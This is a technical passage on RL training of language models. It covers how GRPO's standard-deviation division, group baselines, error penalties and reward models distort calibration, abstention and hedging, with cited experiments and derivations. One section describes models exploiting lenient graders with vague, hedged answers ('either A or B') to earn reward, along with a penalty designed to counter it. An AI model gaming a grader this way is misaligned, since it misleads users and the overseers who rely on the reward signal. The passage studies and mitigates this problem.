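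Stating the penalty in the prompt was a poor substitute for training. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a wrong answer would lose them up to 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of questions wrong. They also trained one model on MATH with varying penalties stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points across penalties from 0 to 10, compared with 34 for separately trained models.

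### Proper scoring rules

A model could instead state a probability and let the user choose the threshold. To train it, a developer needs a reward that is highest, on average, when the stated probability is the true one. Such a reward is called a strictly proper scoring rule. Formally, if outcome $k$ has true probability $q(k)$ and a forecast $p$ earns $S(p,k)$ when $k$ happens, then

$$\sum_k q(k)\,S(q,k) > \sum_k q(k)\,S(p,k) \quad \text{for every } p \neq q$$

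Two common examples are the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and the negative Brier score. For a yes-or-no event with stated probability $\hat p$, the negative Brier score is $-(1-\hat p)^2$ if the event happens and $-\hat p^2$ if it does not. The table gives the average score for an event with a true probability of 0.7. The last column uses the probability given to what happened as the reward, which is a tempting alternative but not a proper one.

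| Stated probability | Log score | Negative Brier score | Probability given to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | −0.61 | −0.21 | 0.58 |
| 0.99 | −1.39 | −0.29 | 0.70 |

The first two rules favor the honest forecast, and the third favors near-certainty.

### GRPO and overconfident forecasts

A proper reward does not ensure calibration if the update rule distorts it. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of biology experiments. The model had to state the probability, from 1% to 99%, that partly switching off a given gene would strongly affect a particular trait of the cell. All runs used the log score as the reward, and none divided by response length, so the bias from that division could not affect the comparison.

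The researchers measured calibration error by sorting forecasts into ten bins and averaging the gap between each bin's mean forecast and how often the effect occurred in that bin. They counted a forecast as accurate if it was on the right side of 50%.

| Method | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.040 | 68% |
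| PPO | 0.038 | 67% |

GRPO made forecasts badly overconfident, and removing its division by the group's standard deviation fixed the problem. The reward was the same in every run, so the bias came from the update rule. A developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed, because accuracy doesn't measure how far a forecast is from 50%.

The size of GRPO's error depends partly on when training stopped. Bereket and Leskovec chose the checkpoint where the other methods had their best validation reward and used it for GRPO too. GRPO's validation reward had begun to fall much earlier, so an earlier checkpoint might have been less overconfident.

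They also ran a simulation with 20 categories of events, each with its own true probability, and a minimal model that chose one of 99 possible forecasts. Under GRPO, the model's forecasts went to 0.99 for every category with a true probability above 0.5 and to 0.01 for every category with a true probability below 0.5. The other methods gave calibrated forecasts. PPO's cap on probability ratios made no difference, even when very tight.

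### How the division changes the target

All responses in a group forecast the same event, so GRPO scores them against the same outcome. GRPO divides by the spread of scores in each group, and across similar questions that spread can differ depending on whether the event happened.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, worked out the effect for any number of outcomes. Let $\sigma_k$ be the standard deviation of the scores that the model's forecasts receive when outcome $k$ happens. Dividing by it gives that outcome a weight of $q(k)/\sigma_k$ instead of $q(k)$. For large groups, the average update is therefore the one that would be correct if the true probabilities were

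$$\tilde q(k) = \frac{q(k)/\sigma_k}{\sum_j q(j)/\sigma_j}$$

The full formula adds a small constant to each $\sigma$ to avoid division by zero. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and the spreads are 0.1 when it happens and 0.2 when it does not. The weights are 0.7/0.1 = 7 and 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, so the target becomes 7/8.5, or about 0.82. It would stay at 0.7 only if the spreads were equal.

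The spreads tend to differ in the direction that causes overconfidence. If the model's forecasts cluster around $\hat p$, a small change $d$ in the forecast changes the log score by about $d/\hat p$ when the event happens and $d/(1-\hat p)$ when it does not. For a forecast above 50%, scores therefore vary more when the event fails to happen, and GRPO gives those groups less weight. The ratio of the spreads is $(1-\hat p)/\hat p$, and the Brier score gives the same ratio. Putting it into the formula gives

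$$\frac{\tilde q}{1-\tilde q} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$$

A model that correctly states 0.7 has a target of 0.84. If it moves to 0.84, the target becomes 0.93. The target stays above the forecast until the forecast reaches the highest value allowed. The honest forecast is stable only when the true probability is exactly 0.5, which explains why the simulated forecasts all went to 0.01 or 0.99.

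### AlphaBet's test of the division

Ye, Zhang and colleagues tested the effect with AlphaBet, a system that trains a model to search dated news articles and forecast real events. They trained GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division, using each scoring rule as the reward. The Brier loss in the table is the sum of squared errors over all possible outcomes. It ranges from 0 to 2, with lower values better, and a forecast in an unusable format receives a loss of 2.

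| Reward | Loss, with division | Loss, without | Unusable, with division | Unusable, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 of 3,188 | 3 of 3,188 |
| Log score | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 of 3,188 | 13 of 3,188 |

The run with the log score is the cleaner test, because unusable forecasts account for roughly half of the difference in loss in the other run. That difference remained significant when the researchers excluded those forecasts. With the log score and the division, training made forecasts worse than the untrained model's, which had a loss of 0.731. Spreading probability evenly over the outcomes would have given a loss of 0.771.

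The accuracy of the model's top choice did not differ significantly in either comparison. The division mainly harmed calibration, making the forecasts too extreme.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues caution that the division does not always cause overconfidence. It is guaranteed to do so only if more likely outcomes have smaller spreads. In the example above, swapping the two spreads would turn 0.7 into 0.54, which is too cautious. With three outcomes at 50%, 30% and 20% and spreads of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the targets would be 33%, 40% and 27%, so the model would learn to favor the second outcome over the most likely one.

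The formula also describes a single update with the evidence held fixed. In AlphaBet, each response in a group searches for its own evidence, so the formula is only an approximate guide to the result of training.

### How the division can cancel an error penalty

The same division can cancel the effect of making the penalty for wrong answers larger. Suppose a group contains two attempts at an answer and two abstentions. If both attempts are right, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and GRPO gives the attempts an advantage of +1. If both are wrong and the penalty is 10, the rewards are −10, −10, 0 and 0, and the attempts get an advantage of −1, as they would with a penalty of 1 or 100.

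For questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, the size of the penalty therefore has no effect. If the model can't tell these questions apart, it learns to answer whenever it is right more than half the time, even if the penalty implies a threshold of 91%. The penalty still has some influence when a group contains both right and wrong answers. Mohamadi and colleagues trained on the logic puzzles with Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, so this problem does not affect those results. A developer who copied their rewards into ordinary GRPO might see much less abstention.

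### Hard questions, easy questions and noisy scores

When the reward is 0 or 1 and the model states no probability, the division has only the milder effect described in the first section. It changes how much each question counts but not which answer is best for it. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias because it gives too much weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right.

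Removing the division may then have little effect on accuracy. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model reached 52.6% on GSM8K with standard GRPO, and two runs of Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4%. The difference between the methods was no larger than the variation between runs, and training lasted only 80 steps.

Scores from a reward model contain noise, and the division amplifies chance differences between equally good responses, just as it amplifies small differences in length under a discount. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved the quality and variety of responses from models trained on such scores. Removing it had little effect when the reward was sparse and free of noise.

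*DAPO*'s filter, which discards prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong, would not solve either problem. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes the filter as changing which groups contribute to training. When rewards depend on noisy scores or stated probabilities, they nearly always vary within a group, so the group would pass the filter.

### Overconfidence from the group baseline

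Even without the division, GRPO can concentrate too much probability on one answer. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the spread of human answers to opinion questions. An answer received a higher reward if more people gave it, and a lower one if other responses in the group repeated it. The penalty for repetition should keep the model from always giving the majority answer.

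With two responses per question, the baseline cancels that penalty. If both responses give the same answer, the penalty lowers their rewards equally and their advantages are zero. If they differ, neither is penalized and the more popular answer gets the higher advantage. The model therefore collapsed onto majority answers, and its squared error relative to the human distribution rose from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected baseline, which credits each response with its effect on the whole group's reward, reduced the error to 0.08.

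This is another update bias, but it arises only when a response's reward depends on the other responses. In the biology experiment, each forecast's score was independent of the others, so subtracting the group's average did no harm.

### Uncertain wording in reward models

A reward model can discourage hedging even when the return and the update are sound. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Relying on the Unreliable*, which studied models from 2023. They used a public reward model to score answers about a country's capital that were introduced in different ways. Plain statements scored highest, averaging 4.03, followed by expressions of certainty at 0.82 and expressions of uncertainty at −1.86.

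The imbalance was much smaller in the human preference data behind this reward model, where uncertain expressions appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones. As with length, a slight preference in the data can become a large difference in score. Zhou and colleagues also compared successive GPT-3 models. The versions from before preference training expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, while the version trained on human preferences expressed certainty more often. This fits the reward model's scores, although OpenAI may have changed other things between versions.

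Removing hedges affects users as well. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as they relied on answers that expressed certainty.

Newer reward models still penalize uncertainty. Fein and colleagues tested how reward models rank answers when some express doubt. A hedged wrong answer should rank above a confident wrong one, but every model ranked the confident one higher. The models' accuracy in choosing the correct answer also fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer expressed uncertainty.

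The method that Fein and colleagues used against length bias also reduced the bias against hedging in all the models. Where a reward model could already identify the correct answer, it still preferred direct wording after the correction, so the method did not reward hedging in every case.

Language models used as judges may have the same fault. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues that found such judges penalize markers of uncertainty.

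### When vague answers score well

Other graders can encourage too much hedging. Suppose a grader gives a reward of 1 to any response that mentions the right answer. A model that gives answer A a 50% chance of being right and answer B a 30% chance earns 0.5 on average by writing "A", and 0.8 by writing "either A or B". A grader that subtracts points for false claims but not for omissions can also encourage too much hedging, because a vague statement is rarely false.

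*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) addresses this problem in training a model to write long image captions. A judge compares each caption with a reference caption and checks the differences against the image. The paper treats hedging as a form of reward exploitation, so the judge counts "possibly" or "A or B" as an error when the image clearly settles the matter. The method also multiplies the reward by

$$\exp\big(-c\,\max(0,\ n_{\text{amb}} - n_{\text{free}})\big)$$

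where $n_{\text{amb}}$ is the number of ambiguous phrases, $n_{\text{free}}$ is an allowance that depends on length, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. A few honest doubts therefore cost nothing. If the judge finds no differences at all, the caption gets a neutral reward instead of full marks, so that the model cannot earn the maximum by saying almost nothing.

The experiments show a related kind of caution. When the judge gave each caption a single overall score, training quickly reduced false claims, but captions became much shorter and left out more facts. Scoring individual differences largely avoided the shortening and omissions. These results concern omission and length, so they are only indirect evidence about hedging in words.

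### Discounting, bootstrapping and hedging in words

None of these studies shows that discounting or bootstrapping changes how often a model hedges in words. Bereket and Leskovec measured stated probabilities, but their version of PPO used the observed reward minus a value estimate, which corresponds to λ = 1, so their result does not test bootstrapping even for that measure. The closest evidence on including length in the return comes from Lamparth and colleagues, whose per-token penalty raised stated confidence while accuracy fell.

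Discounting could plausibly discourage hedging, because hedges take up tokens. If the verifier ignores hedges, a discount of 0.999 per token makes a correct response with a 10-token hedge worth about 1% less than the same response without it. If all the responses in a group are correct, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of their rewards could turn this small difference into a strong push against hedging.

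Bootstrapping could discourage hedging through a misleading correlation. Hedged answers are wrong more often, mainly because models hedge more on hard questions. A value network might therefore learn to lower its estimate after a hedge, for example from 0.6 to 0.4. At λ = 0.95, the hedge would have an advantage of about −0.2 and continuing without one would have an advantage near 0, even if both led to the same answer. At λ = 1, both choices would have the same average advantage.

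An experimenter could test these predictions by training on questions with a 0/1 verifier, varying only γ or only λ, and counting hedges in responses matched for difficulty and correctness. Because a discount shortens responses in general, the γ experiment would also need to check whether hedges disappear faster than other optional words.
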